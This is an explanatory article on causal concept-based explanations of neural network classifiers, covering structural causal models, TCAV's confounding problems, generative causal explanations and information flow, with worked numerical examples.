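# Structural causal models of concepts for explaining neural networks: what is assumed and what it supports

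## What is a causal explanation of a classifier in terms of concepts?

A causal concept explanation describes how a machine-learning model's output would change if properties of the input that a person would recognise, such as stripes or grey hair, were changed. Researchers develop such explanations mainly for neural networks that classify images. These networks take pixels as input, but doctors and engineers can rarely learn what they want to know from a list of important pixels. The word "causal" matters because a property can accompany a prediction in thousands of images without influencing it.

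### Classifiers, concepts and generators

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $X$ and returns a prediction $\hat Y$. For images, $X$ is a grid of pixel values and $\hat Y$ is a probability for each class, or just the most probable class. People have labelled the training images with the true class $Y$, and training adjusts $f$ until $\hat Y$ agrees with $Y$ most of the time. An explanation of the classifier explains $\hat Y$, including when it differs from $Y$.

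*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept $C$ as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning comes from a human. Some datasets come with concept labels. In CelebA, for example, each of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling" and "young".

If a dataset has no concept labels, a method can use latent factors instead. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes latent variables as part of the model but not of the dataset. A latent factor is a latent variable from which a generative model produces the input. It may or may not correspond to something a person can name, such as the thickness of a pen stroke.

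A generative model runs in the opposite direction to a classifier. An image arises in the world, on Kingma and Welling's account, when there is first an object, then its three-dimensional form, then a projection onto a pixel grid. The classifier goes from the pixels back to the class, while the generative model imitates the forward process. One common type, the variational autoencoder (VAE), has three parts. The prior $p(z)$ is a simple distribution over the latent factors $z$, usually a standard normal. The decoder is a neural network that turns a draw from the prior into an input, so it serves as the generator $g$. The encoder is a second network, which takes an input $x$ and returns a distribution $q(z|x)$ over the latent factors that probably produced it. Training maximises

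$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

over the training inputs. The first term rewards the decoder for reconstructing $x$ from its code. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior. Without it, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the codes can collapse into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and a draw from an empty region may decode to nonsense.

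The usual procedure for explaining a classifier this way is to change one factor, decode, and run the classifier on the result. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, insist that the changed input be one that could occur naturally. Their example of an explanation that fails this requirement is telling a loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if the number of late payments had been negative.

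### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) has one equation per variable. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give the general form, which in slightly different letters is

$$V_i := h_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the parents of $V_i$, meaning its direct causes within the model, and $U_i$ is a noise term for everything else that affects it. The sign := means that the left side takes its value from the right side, and not the reverse. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children.

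The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if somebody presses it, 0 if not), and the meat cooks according to the flame. With the gas on high, level 3, and the igniter pressed, the meat comes out well done. Suppose somebody then pours in kerosene and lights it so that the flame is low, whatever the gas level. This is an intervention, written do(Flame = 1). It replaces the equation for the flame with a constant, which cuts the arrows into the flame and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat comes out rare and the gas level stays at 3. By contrast, an onlooker who saw a low flame on a grill without this intervention could infer that the gas was low.

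A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use the model $B := 3A + U$, where $U$ is standard normal noise, and suppose that someone has observed $A = 2$ and $B = 6.5$. What would $B$ have been, had $A$ been 1? The observation fixes the noise at $U = 0.5$. Setting $A$ to 1 and keeping that noise gives $B = 3.5$. The intervention do(A = 1) on a fresh case, with the noise unknown, gives only a normal distribution around 3. (Much of the literature on explaining models uses "counterfactual explanation" more loosely, for any similar input that gets a different prediction. Bjøru and colleagues call those contrastive explanations to keep the two apart.)

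A hidden common cause is an unmodelled variable that influences two modelled ones and so makes them correlate. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe two genes that have the same strong correlation with a bodily trait. Knocking out gene A weakens the trait, but knocking out gene B has no effect on it, because B and the trait only share a cause. We can't tell from the correlations alone which gene affects the trait.

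### A worked example: planes and sky

Suppose a collection of pictures has two binary concepts, "plane shape" and "sky". Each is present in half the pictures, and the two are both present or both absent in 90% of them, because photographers often choose to photograph planes in flight. A classifier predicts "plane" exactly when the plane shape is present and does not use the sky.

| Plane shape | Sky | Share of pictures | Prediction |
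|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 45% | plane |
| yes | no | 5% | plane |
| no | yes | 5% | not plane |
| no | no | 45% | not plane |

An observer who knows nothing of the classifier's workings might compare its output on pictures with and without sky. Write $\hat Y = 1$ for "plane". Then

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid \text{sky}) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid \text{no sky}) = \frac{0.45}{0.50} - \frac{0.05}{0.50} = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8.$$

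On a scale that ends at 1, sky looks very important.

Now paint sky into every picture, or paint it out of every picture, and leave the rest as it was. In the graph, the photographer's choice has arrows to both concepts, both concepts have arrows to the picture $X$, and $X$ has an arrow to $\hat Y$. Painting cuts the arrow from the photographer to the sky. Half the pictures still contain a plane shape, whichever way the painting went, so

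$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid do(\text{sky})) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid do(\text{no sky})) = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.$$

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, call this second difference the causal concept effect.

A user who has only the observed gap can't tell whether a classifier uses shape or sky. A second classifier could ignore shape and predict "plane" with probability 0.9 when there is sky and 0.1 when there is none. Its observed rates would be the same as those of the classifier that uses shape, and so would its gap of 0.8. But painting sky in or out would change its output by the full 0.8. On pictures of planes parked in a windowless hangar, the classifier that uses shape gets every picture right, while the one that uses sky gets one in ten right.

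In this example, observational data is enough to correct the mistake. The prediction is the same with and without sky, both among pictures with a plane shape and among pictures without one, so averaging the two comparisons gives the correct effect of 0. This correction requires labels for the shape, some pictures in which shape and sky disagree, and knowledge that no other factor is associated with both the sky and the prediction. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all such factors for natural photographs, so they try to change the image itself.

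### How concept scores can mislead

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard concept score, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). An analyst collects example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and random other pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's activations in one layer. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of pictures from a class, such as zebras, for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the network's score for the class.

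A score near 1 means the concept pushes the classifier towards the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). The method is still widely used. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) count it among the fundamental tools of the field, but they find its score unstable because it records only whether each step raises the output, not by how much.

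The small step manipulates the network's internal state, so TCAV is not purely correlational, but the direction of the step depends on correlations in the example pictures. Suppose that one layer of the plane classifier contains a noise-free number for shape and a noisy number for sky. A linear classifier trained to pick out sky pictures does best by using both numbers, because shape is a 90% reliable predictor of sky. The "sky" direction therefore tilts towards shape. The network's output rises with shape, so a step along the tilted direction raises the plane score for every picture, and sky receives the maximum TCAV score of 1.0. An analyst could remove the tilt by choosing example pictures in which planes are equally common with and without sky, but only after realising that plane shape needed balancing.

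Goyal and colleagues built a very similar case using images of a single bar, with its orientation as the class and its colour, red or green, as the concept. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The trained network gave the same answer when they flipped a bar's colour, so the true effect of colour was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0. When they balanced the colours across the classes, TCAV correctly assigned colour no importance.

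The same problem appears with photographs of skin lesions. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a cancer classifier on images that never contained the outline of a microscope lens. They then audited it with sets of images into which they had pasted this artefact, mostly on melanomas. As the correlation between artefact and melanoma in the audit images rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe (a classifier that reads a concept off a layer's activations) gave the artefact a growing share of the total importance, up to 12%. Scores based on concept activation vectors stayed high and drifted. A network can react to an object that was absent from its training data, so the true effect need not be exactly zero. But the network was the same in every audit, so the changes in the scores came from the audit images. Rane and colleagues' own method, which credits a concept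 only with what the other concepts and the class don't already account for, kept the artefact below 1%.

In a more ambiguous example, Bjøru and colleagues explained a network that rates CelebA faces as attractive or not. Among women whom the network had rated unattractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995. Yet the estimated probability that adding arched eyebrows would flip the prediction was 0.034 for young women in that group. They suggest that correlated concepts may have inflated the TCAV score. They may be right, but the two numbers also measure different things. A concept that slightly raised the network's output for every face, but moved almost none across the decision threshold, would produce the same pattern without any confounding. The 0.034 estimate also depends on a learned image generator.

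Shah (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, warns that an explanation can appear correct even though the concept is neither necessary nor sufficient for the output. Sky in the plane example is neither, since removing it doesn't change the prediction and adding it doesn't make the classifier predict a plane. Canizales (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, finds that existing concept methods either establish no causal link to the prediction or can handle only one concept at a time.

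### The world, the generator and the network

The claim "sky matters for planes" could be about the world that produced the pictures, the network that classifies them, or a generator trained to imitate them. It can be true of any one of these and false of the other two. Bjøru and colleagues therefore separate three components: a causal model over the concepts, a map $X = g(C, W)$ from the concepts $C$ and the leftover factors $W$ (everything in the picture that the concepts don't describe) to the input $X$, and the network $\hat Y = f(X)$.

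The world and the network differ even in the direction of causation. The pixels cause the prediction, because the network computes it from them, but they do not cause the true class. In Goyal and colleagues' example of a handwritten 7, the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the ink. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore make it a principle to derive an explanation from the classifier's output and never from the true classes.

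Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that explaining a network would still differ from explaining the world even if the network were perfectly accurate and the explanation perfectly faithful. Accuracy is how well the network's outputs match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the network. Neither shows how those outcomes come about. For example, a network might predict a disease perfectly from a feature of brain scans that is only a by-product of the disease, and a faithful explanation would then cite that feature. To learn whether the feature drives the disease, a scientist needs outside evidence, such as an experiment on the disease itself, though the explanation can help the scientist choose which experiment to run.

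A learned generator adds another source of error to claims about the network. Suppose someone trains a generator on the plane pictures with sky as its only adjustable concept. When set to sky, it will also draw a plane nine times in ten, because that is how often the two appear together in the training pictures. When set to no sky, it will draw a plane one time in ten. The classifier that uses only shape will then give "plane" rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the false gap of 0.8 will reappear, this time presented as the effect of an intervention. Bjøru and colleagues describe the same risk with faces, where a generator that has learned only to make people older may also turn their hair grey. They address this by training the generator on age and hair colour as separate inputs, and they checked the separation by looking at the pictures. Goyal and colleagues expect their generator, a VAE, to reduce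 such confounding but probably not to remove it. As a check, they add a dummy concept unrelated to the class and see whether its estimated effect is near zero. They write that an estimate that fails this test is probably badly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong.

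## Which arrows are known and which are assumed?

Most causal concept explanations use a version of the same chain, in which latent factors or concepts cause the input and the input causes the prediction. Anyone who can run the network can check the arrow from input to prediction. The arrow from factors to input holds for the explainer's own generator, but researchers can only assume that the world produces images in the same way. They rely on expert judgment for the arrows between concepts, or on statistical estimates that require further assumptions.

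### From the input to the prediction

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the true features of an object from the inputs that someone plugs into the algorithm. Normally the two agree. But an analyst can give an input a value that the object doesn't have and run the algorithm anyway, without knowing how the true features influence each other. If $T$ is the set of inputs that the analyst sets and $R$ is the rest, then

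$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_R)],$$

where $X_R$ keeps its usual distribution. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output. Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, add that the input is also the only possible cause of the prediction, which rules out a hidden common cause of the two.

The distinction between setting an input and observing it matters even here. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the two binary inputs are always equal and are 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 0.5 above its average. Shapley values are a common way to divide such a difference among the inputs. They average what each input adds over every order of adding them. If the calculation conditions on the observed $x_2 = 1$, then $x_1$ must also be 1, so $x_2$ gets a credit of 0.25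 even though the output does not depend on it. If the calculation sets $x_2$ to 1 instead, $x_2$ gets zero credit.

Getting that zero requires evaluating $f$ at (0, 1), a combination that never occurs in the data. A network will return a prediction for any grid of pixels, but someone who wants to understand its behaviour on real photographs may not care about most such grids. This is why O'Shaughnessy and colleagues want changed inputs that could occur naturally, and they need a generator to produce them.

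One can also edit the input directly. *OCCAM* (2026) removes one concept from an image, runs the classifier again and records how the scores change, without access to the network's internals. The edit certainly causes the change in scores, but whether removing the concept causes it depends on how the image is edited. Erasing the sky, for example, requires putting something else in its place, and the classifier may react to the replacement.

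### From the factors to the input

*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) distinguishes the generative process that produced the data from the generative model trained to imitate it. In the model, the arrow from factors to input is known because the program samples the factors and computes an image from them. In the best case, the model also recovers all the causal information in the process. But training only compares the model's images with real ones, and quite different sets of factors can produce the same collection of images.

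This distinction explains how O'Shaughnessy and colleagues can say that their method does not require "knowledge of causal structure" and yet fix a causal graph before training starts. In their graph, causal factors $a$ and style factors $b$ cause the input, the input causes the prediction, and all the factors are independent. Both statements are true because the graph describes a machine that they build. Their program draws $a$ and $b$ independently, so the factors behind the generated images are independent whatever the world is like. A user doesn't have to know whether age causes grey hair. The independence also means that observing a value of $a$ reveals nothing about $b$, so that

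$$p(\hat y \mid do(a)) = p(\hat y \mid a).$$

The information flow from $a$ to $\hat Y$, a measure of causal influence, therefore equals their ordinary mutual information. The paper acknowledges that this causal reading is "predicated on our modeling decisions", since mutual information in general measures only correlation.

The user gives up control over what the factors mean. In the earlier example, plane shape and sky agree in 90% of the pictures. A generator with independent factors can't match this data with one factor per concept, but it can match it exactly if $a$ determines whether there is a plane shape and $b$, independently, determines whether the sky agrees with it. If the classifier uses only shape, changing $a$ always changes the prediction and changing $b$ never does, which is what the method looks for. But a person who varies $a$ and watches the picture will usually see the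 plane and the sky appear together. To find out which of them the classifier uses, that person would have to look at the rarer pictures in which they disagree.

The program's independent draws also don't guarantee that the codes the encoder assigns to real images are independent. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that priors that encourage independence more strongly would make their graph more valid. They leave causal relations among the factors to future work.

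### Between the concepts

Two concepts can be dependent even when the graph has no arrow between them. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018) defines a disentangled causal process as one in which several factors cause the input and none causes another, but a common cause may influence them all. *On Causally Disentangled Representations* (2021) adopts the same definition. According to *C-Disentanglement* (2023), we generally cannot observe either the factors or the variables that confound them, and a method that ignores confounding in effect assumes there is none. It proposes using available labels as an informed guess at the common cause.

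The choice of graph can change the answer completely. Suppose the classifier uses only plane shape, and consider three graphs that fit the plane pictures equally well:

- A photographer's choice causes both the shape and the sky, as before. The effect of setting the sky is 0.
- The shape causes the sky. Setting the sky cuts that arrow, and the effect is again 0.
- The sky causes the shape, as it might in a video game that adds planes more often when it draws sky. Setting the sky now raises the probability of a plane shape from 0.1 to 0.9, so the effect is 0.8.

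The network is the same in all three cases. With the last graph, 0.8 is the correct estimate of what would happen if the sky changed and whatever depends on it changed too, but we can't use it to determine whether the network uses the sky.

Researchers get these arrows in different ways. Bjøru and colleagues used statistical tests on the CelebA labels and had a language model choose the arrows' directions. They also treated age and gender as independent, although the two correlate in the data. Moreira and colleagues' method takes the concept graph as input, either from experts or from an algorithm that estimates it. They can impose only one constraint with certainty, that no arrow leaves the prediction, because a network's output never causes the concepts in the input it was computed from.

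### Five relations between factor and concept

So far "latent factor" and "concept" have been almost interchangeable, but the methods connect them in five different ways:

1. The latent factor is itself the concept, and a person names it after watching the picture change, as in the graph $(a, b) \to X \to \hat Y$ of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues.
2. A switch $s$ and a variant $v$ make up the concept: Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, multiply the two, so that $s$ adds or removes the bottom stroke of a letter and $v$ sets its length.
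3. Other concepts and a noise term cause the concept, which Bjøru and colleagues write as $C_i := h_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$, followed by $(C, W) \to X \to \hat Y$.
4. The parts of a higher concept cause it: Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, treat "bicycle" as an effect of its wheels, frame and handlebars.
5. The model reads the concept off the input, as in the graph $X \to C \to \hat Y$ that Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, use for language models that classify text.

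Bjøru and colleagues draw the arrow from concept to input, while Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues draw it from input to concept. Both can be right because their concepts are different variables. For Bjøru and colleagues, a concept is a property of what is photographed, such as a person's grey hair, which causes grey pixels in the image. For Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues, a concept is part of how a language model interprets a text. When the model diagnoses a patient from a written description, "sensitivity to light" represents the model's reading of that description, including which diseases it treats the symptom as evidence for, whether or not the patient has the symptom.

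Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues require that nothing in the graph cause the text, that the prediction cause nothing, and that the text affect the prediction only through the concepts. The first two requirements follow from how a classifier works. The third is an assumption, since the model may respond to something in the text that none of the concepts describe.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, satisfy that third requirement by construction. A wrapper takes the output of a frozen network's last hidden layer, turns it into one vector per concept, and computes a new prediction from those vectors alone. The measured effects are therefore effects within the wrapper, which is all that Rountree and colleagues claim. Training ties a vector's length to the presence of its concept but leaves its direction free to express how the concept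 appears, so the direction might carry other information too. Moreira and colleagues mention earlier evidence that graded concept scores can leak information in this way.

The direction of the arrow in Kong and colleagues' graph is harder to justify. In a traditional hierarchical model, "bicycle" causes its parts, and the parts are independent given the bicycle. Such a model may put the wheels in the wrong place unless it also has arrows between the parts. Kong and colleagues say instead that a picture shows a bicycle only if its parts fit together, and that this selection makes the parts depend on one another without any arrows between them. They prefer this graph because it is simpler.

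Simplicity is a reason to choose a graph, but it doesn't test the graph. The two possible directions of the arrow imply different effects when we intervene. If the wheels cause "bicycle", then setting "bicycle" from outside should leave the wheels unchanged. Yet the image generators that Kong and colleagues study work from abstract concepts down to details. When the researchers strengthened a feature for a cat's full face, both the facial structure and the fur pattern changed. So the arrow in the generator runs opposite to the one the researchers assume in the world.

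### What the graphs need

Each of these graphs needs some of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it permits | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Latent factors are independent | Treating the association between a factor and the prediction as the factor's causal influence | The middle and bottom strokes of letters, which occur together in every E |
| There are no hidden common causes | Estimating interventions from observational data, and keeping a case's noise terms for a counterfactual | Gender and smiling correlate because of how somebody chose the photographs |
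| The concepts suffice to predict the output | Explaining the prediction by the listed concepts alone | A bird classifier uses the crest, but the list has only plumage colours |
| Leftover factors are independent of the concepts | Changing a concept while the rest of the picture stays fixed | "Young" is on the list and bags under the eyes are not, so an "old" version of a face keeps its young eyes |
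| There are no cycles | Computing each variable once, in order from causes to effects | A language model takes sarcasm as a sign of a negative review, and negativity as a sign of sarcasm |

Tran and colleagues reject full independence because the concepts that help explain a classifier tend to occur together. They let the switches correlate and require only that the switches as a group be independent of the variants and style factors. Mutual information then equals causal influence for all the switches together, but not for each one separately. In the plane example, with a classifier that uses only shape, the shape and the sky together share 1 bit of information with the prediction, all of it causal. The sky alone shares about 0.53 bits with the prediction but has no influence on it.

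Hidden common causes are difficult to rule out. Moreira and colleagues require independent noise terms and add a training penalty that pushes the learned noise terms towards independence. The penalty makes their explainer's equations more consistent with that requirement, but it can't show that there is no hidden common cause in the world. Similarly, a generator that draws shape and sky independently can't show that they are independent in photographs.

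Moreira and colleagues call the completeness of the concepts a strong assumption. They measure completeness by how accurately a model can predict the network's output from the concepts alone. A high score is necessary for their explanation but does not make it causal. In the plane example, sky alone predicts the shape classifier's output 90% of the time. They therefore also require the graph to contain all the mechanisms that produce the output. Bjøru and colleagues assume less, because their leftover factors $W$ represent whatever the concepts leave out. They require only that the list of concepts be rich enough to reveal part of the network's logic. They warn against listing only the concepts that a network ought to use, since this could hide the unwanted behaviour that an explanation should expose.

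Bjøru and colleagues break the condition on leftover factors in their own experiment. They set $W$ to the whole original photograph, which still contains the old value of every concept, and rely on the generator to overwrite those values. An intervention strictly requires only that changing a concept not change $W$, which can be true even if the two correlate through a common cause. But the correlation still makes it harder to train a generator that changes one without the other.

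If the arrows form a cycle, the equations may have no solution or more than one. For example, no pair of binary values satisfies both $A := B$ and $B := 1 - A$. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues still allow cycles, arguing that the concepts in a language model may influence each other, and they use a discovery algorithm that can handle cycles. Within a single pass through the model's layers, information flows only forward, so a cycle can appear there only when an analyst uses one variable for a concept that the model represents in several layers.

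## How are causal factors found without labelled concepts?

When a dataset has no concept labels, a method can use the classifier's predictions to find causal factors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train a generator so that changing a causal factor $a$ changes the prediction, while changing a style factor $b$ changes the image but not the prediction.

In the graph $(a, b) \to X \to \hat Y$, both groups have an arrow to the input, so the difference between them has to come from the generator. If everything in the input that the classifier responds to depends on $a$ alone, then only $a$ affects the prediction. Training is meant to find a generator for which this holds.

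### The objective

Training looks for the generator $g$ that maximises

$$I(a;\hat Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(g(a,b)),\, p(X)\big).$$

The first term is the mutual information between the causal factors and the prediction. It equals $H(\hat Y) - H(\hat Y \mid a)$, where $H$ is entropy, so it measures how much knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about the predicted class. The second term, $D$, increases as the generated inputs become more like real ones. For images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use the VAE's usual training objective as $D$. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

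Without the first term, this would be an ordinary VAE, and the features the classifier uses could be spread over all the factors. Without the second, the generator could produce any image that changes the classifier's output. For a classifier of digits, it might learn two noise patterns that the classifier confidently assigns to opposite classes, and let $a$ switch between them. The influence of $a$ would then be as large as possible, but the user would learn nothing about how the classifier treats digits.

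No term penalises the influence of $b$. It is limited only indirectly, through the identity

$$I(a,b;\hat Y) = I(a;\hat Y) + I(b;\hat Y \mid a) \le H(\hat Y).$$

If $I(a;\hat Y)$ is close to $H(\hat Y)$, almost nothing about $\hat Y$ is left for $b$ to determine. A lower value is harder to interpret, because either $b$ still affects the output or the classifier is unsure about many inputs.

The program estimates the first term by sampling. In the experiments on digits, each training step draws 100 values of $a$ from a standard normal distribution and 25 values of $b$ for each of them, decodes all 2,500 combinations and runs the classifier on the resulting images. Averaging the class probabilities over $b$ gives $p(\hat y \mid a)$, and averaging again over $a$ gives $p(\hat y)$. Improving the generator also requires gradients, which measure how the class probabilities respond to small changes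 in the pixels. The method therefore works with any classifier that supplies probabilities and gradients, but not with an online service that returns only the name of a class.

### Information flow

Mutual information is symmetric and does not measure causal influence. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give an example in which two devices copy the same coin toss. The devices share one bit of mutual information because each reveals the state of the other, but setting one by hand does not change the other. They wanted a measure that would be zero in this case. They compare the task to tracing water through a river by adding a dye that the river doesn't normally contain.

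Their measure, information flow, replaces observations with interventions. For the causal factors and the prediction, it is

$$I(a \to \hat Y) = \int p(a) \sum_{\hat y} p(\hat y \mid do(a)) \log \frac{p(\hat y \mid do(a))}{\int p(a')\, p(\hat y \mid do(a'))\, da'}\, da.$$

The numerator inside the logarithm is the distribution of predictions after an intervention sets $a$ to a particular value. The denominator is the same distribution averaged over all the values the intervention could set. If setting $a$ makes no difference to the predictions, the two are equal, so the logarithm and the flow are both zero.

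O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that this quantity equals ordinary mutual information in their graph. Because $a$ and $b$ have no parents and are independent, the joint distribution is

$$p(a,b,x,\hat y) = p(a)\,p(b)\,p(x \mid a,b)\,p(\hat y \mid x),$$

and the proof needs only a few steps:

1. Setting $a$ from outside removes the factor $p(a)$ and leaves the others alone. Averaging over $b$ and $x$ gives $p(\hat y \mid do(a)) = \iint p(\hat y \mid x)\, p(x \mid a,b)\, p(b)\, dx\, db$.
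2. Observing $a$ gives the same integral, but with $p(b \mid a)$ in place of $p(b)$.
3. Since $a$ and $b$ are independent, $p(b \mid a) = p(b)$. The two integrals are therefore equal, and $p(\hat y \mid do(a)) = p(\hat y \mid a)$.
4. Substituting this into the definition turns the denominator into $\int p(a')\,p(\hat y \mid a')\,da' = p(\hat y)$.
5. What remains is $\int p(a) \sum_{\hat y} p(\hat y \mid a) \log \frac{p(\hat y \mid a)}{p(\hat y)}\, da$, which is the definition of $I(a;\hat Y)$.

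If $a$ and $b$ share a cause, setting $a$ still does not change the distribution of $b$, so the integral in step 1 is unchanged. But observing $a$ gives information about the shared cause and therefore about $b$, so $p(b \mid a)$ differs from $p(b)$ and step 3 fails. This is why the sky in the plane pictures has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the prediction of a classifier that uses only the shape, although the flow from sky to prediction is zero.

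An arrow from $b$ to $a$ would invalidate step 3 in the same way, since $b$ would then be a common cause of $a$ and the picture. An arrow from $a$ to $b$ would preserve the equality, because setting $a$ would change $b$ exactly as much as observing $a$ leads us to expect, but the flow would include any influence $a$ has through $b$. Factors within the causal group may also depend on each other, as the switches of Tran and colleagues do.

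O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use information flow because a difference of averages, such as Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect, can miss part of a nonlinear relationship, though it is easier to understand. Suppose a classifier predicts "plane" only for pictures of medium brightness. Comparing the darkest pictures with the brightest gives a difference of zero, although brightness decides every prediction. Information flow is computed over all the values of brightness, so it captures the effect.

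But information flow can miss an influence too. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) consider an output that is 1 exactly when two independent fair coins differ. Whichever way one coin is set, the output is 1 half the time, so the flow from that coin alone is zero. Yet turning over that coin while the other stays fixed always changes the output. If one coin were $a$ and the other $b$, the training objective would measure no influence from $a$, but it would measure the full one bit if both coins were in the causal group. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also analyse a variant, $I(a;\hat Y \mid b)$, which measures the influence of $a$ with $b$ held fixed and gives one bit even when only one coin is in the causal group, but they use the simpler version in their experiments.

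### A classifier with a straight boundary

We can calculate everything by hand when the classifier and the generator are both linear. Let the input be two independent standard normal numbers, and let the classifier be

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid x) = \Phi(n \cdot x),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The vector $n$ is perpendicular to the decision boundary, and its length, here 2, determines how sharply the probability changes at the boundary. The generator is $X = w_a a + w_b b$, where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, with no added noise. Its inputs have exactly the right distribution however we rotate the pair, so only the angle $\theta$ between $w_a$ and $n$ is left to choose.

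Set $a = 1$. Then $n \cdot X$ has mean $2\cos\theta$. It still varies because $b$ does, with variance $4\sin^2\theta$. For a normal variable $U$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the average of $\Phi(U)$ is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+s^2})$, and so

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid do(a=1)) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\cos\theta}{\sqrt{1 + 4\sin^2\theta}}\right).$$

| Angle between $w_a$ and $n$ | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid do(a=1))$ | Information flow from $a$ |
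|---|---|---|
| 0° | $\Phi(2) = 0.977$ | 0.54 bits |
| 45° | $\Phi(0.816) = 0.793$ | 0.21 bits |
| 90° | $\Phi(0) = 0.5$ | 0 bits |

At 0°, $a$ moves the input straight across the boundary and $b$ moves it along the boundary, which has no effect on the prediction. At 90°, the roles are reversed. At 45°, the two factors have equal influence, so neither is a style factor. The prediction is 1 half the time at every angle, so its entropy is always one bit. Even at 0°, where $b$ has no influence, the flow is well below one bit because this classifier's predictions are uncertain near its boundary.

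O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' Proposition 3 generalises this to inputs with $N$ independent standard normal components, one causal factor and $N-1$ style factors. The generator may add noise of variance $\gamma < 1$ to each component, and all its direction vectors have length $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. For any $\lambda > 0$, the objective reaches its maximum when $w_a$ is parallel to $n$ and the style directions are perpendicular to $n$ and to each other. The value of $\lambda$ doesn't matter because the two terms don't conflict. The data spread equally in all directions, so the generator can line up $a$ with the classifier and still match the data distribution.

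Real data usually spread more in some directions than in others, and in that case even perfect training can produce a causal factor that mixes plane shape with sky. If the classifier uses only the shape and $a$ alone determines the shape, then $a$ already has as much influence on the classifier's output as any generator that matches the data could give it, even though the sky usually changes along with the shape.

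The two terms do conflict in the paper's second example, a classifier that returns 1 only when two conditions hold:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(n_1 \cdot x)\,\sigma(n_2 \cdot x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function like $\Phi$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are perpendicular. There are two causal factors and no style factors. The prediction changes most along the diagonal between $n_1$ and $n_2$, so the influence term pushes both factors towards that direction. If the factors coincided, the generated inputs would lie close to a single line, while the real inputs fill the plane. When $\lambda$ is small, the best directions for the two factors are both near the diagonal. As $\lambda$ grows, they move apart on either side of it, towards a right angle.

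A user who saw only the small-$\lambda$ result might conclude that the classifier tests for one thing, when it tests for two. A large $\lambda$ avoids this error but doesn't fully determine the directions, because once they are perpendicular, rotating them together changes neither term. Whether single factors are unique is therefore a separate question.

### Choosing the number of factors

The user must choose the number of causal factors $K$, the number of style factors $L$, and $\lambda$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues propose the following procedure:

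1. Start with style factors only, train for the match with the data, and keep adding factors until the match stops improving. This fixes the total number.
2. Convert one style factor into a causal factor. Raise $\lambda$ until the match is nearly as good as it was in step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until converting another factor no longer raises $I(a;\hat Y)$, and keep the settings from just before that point.

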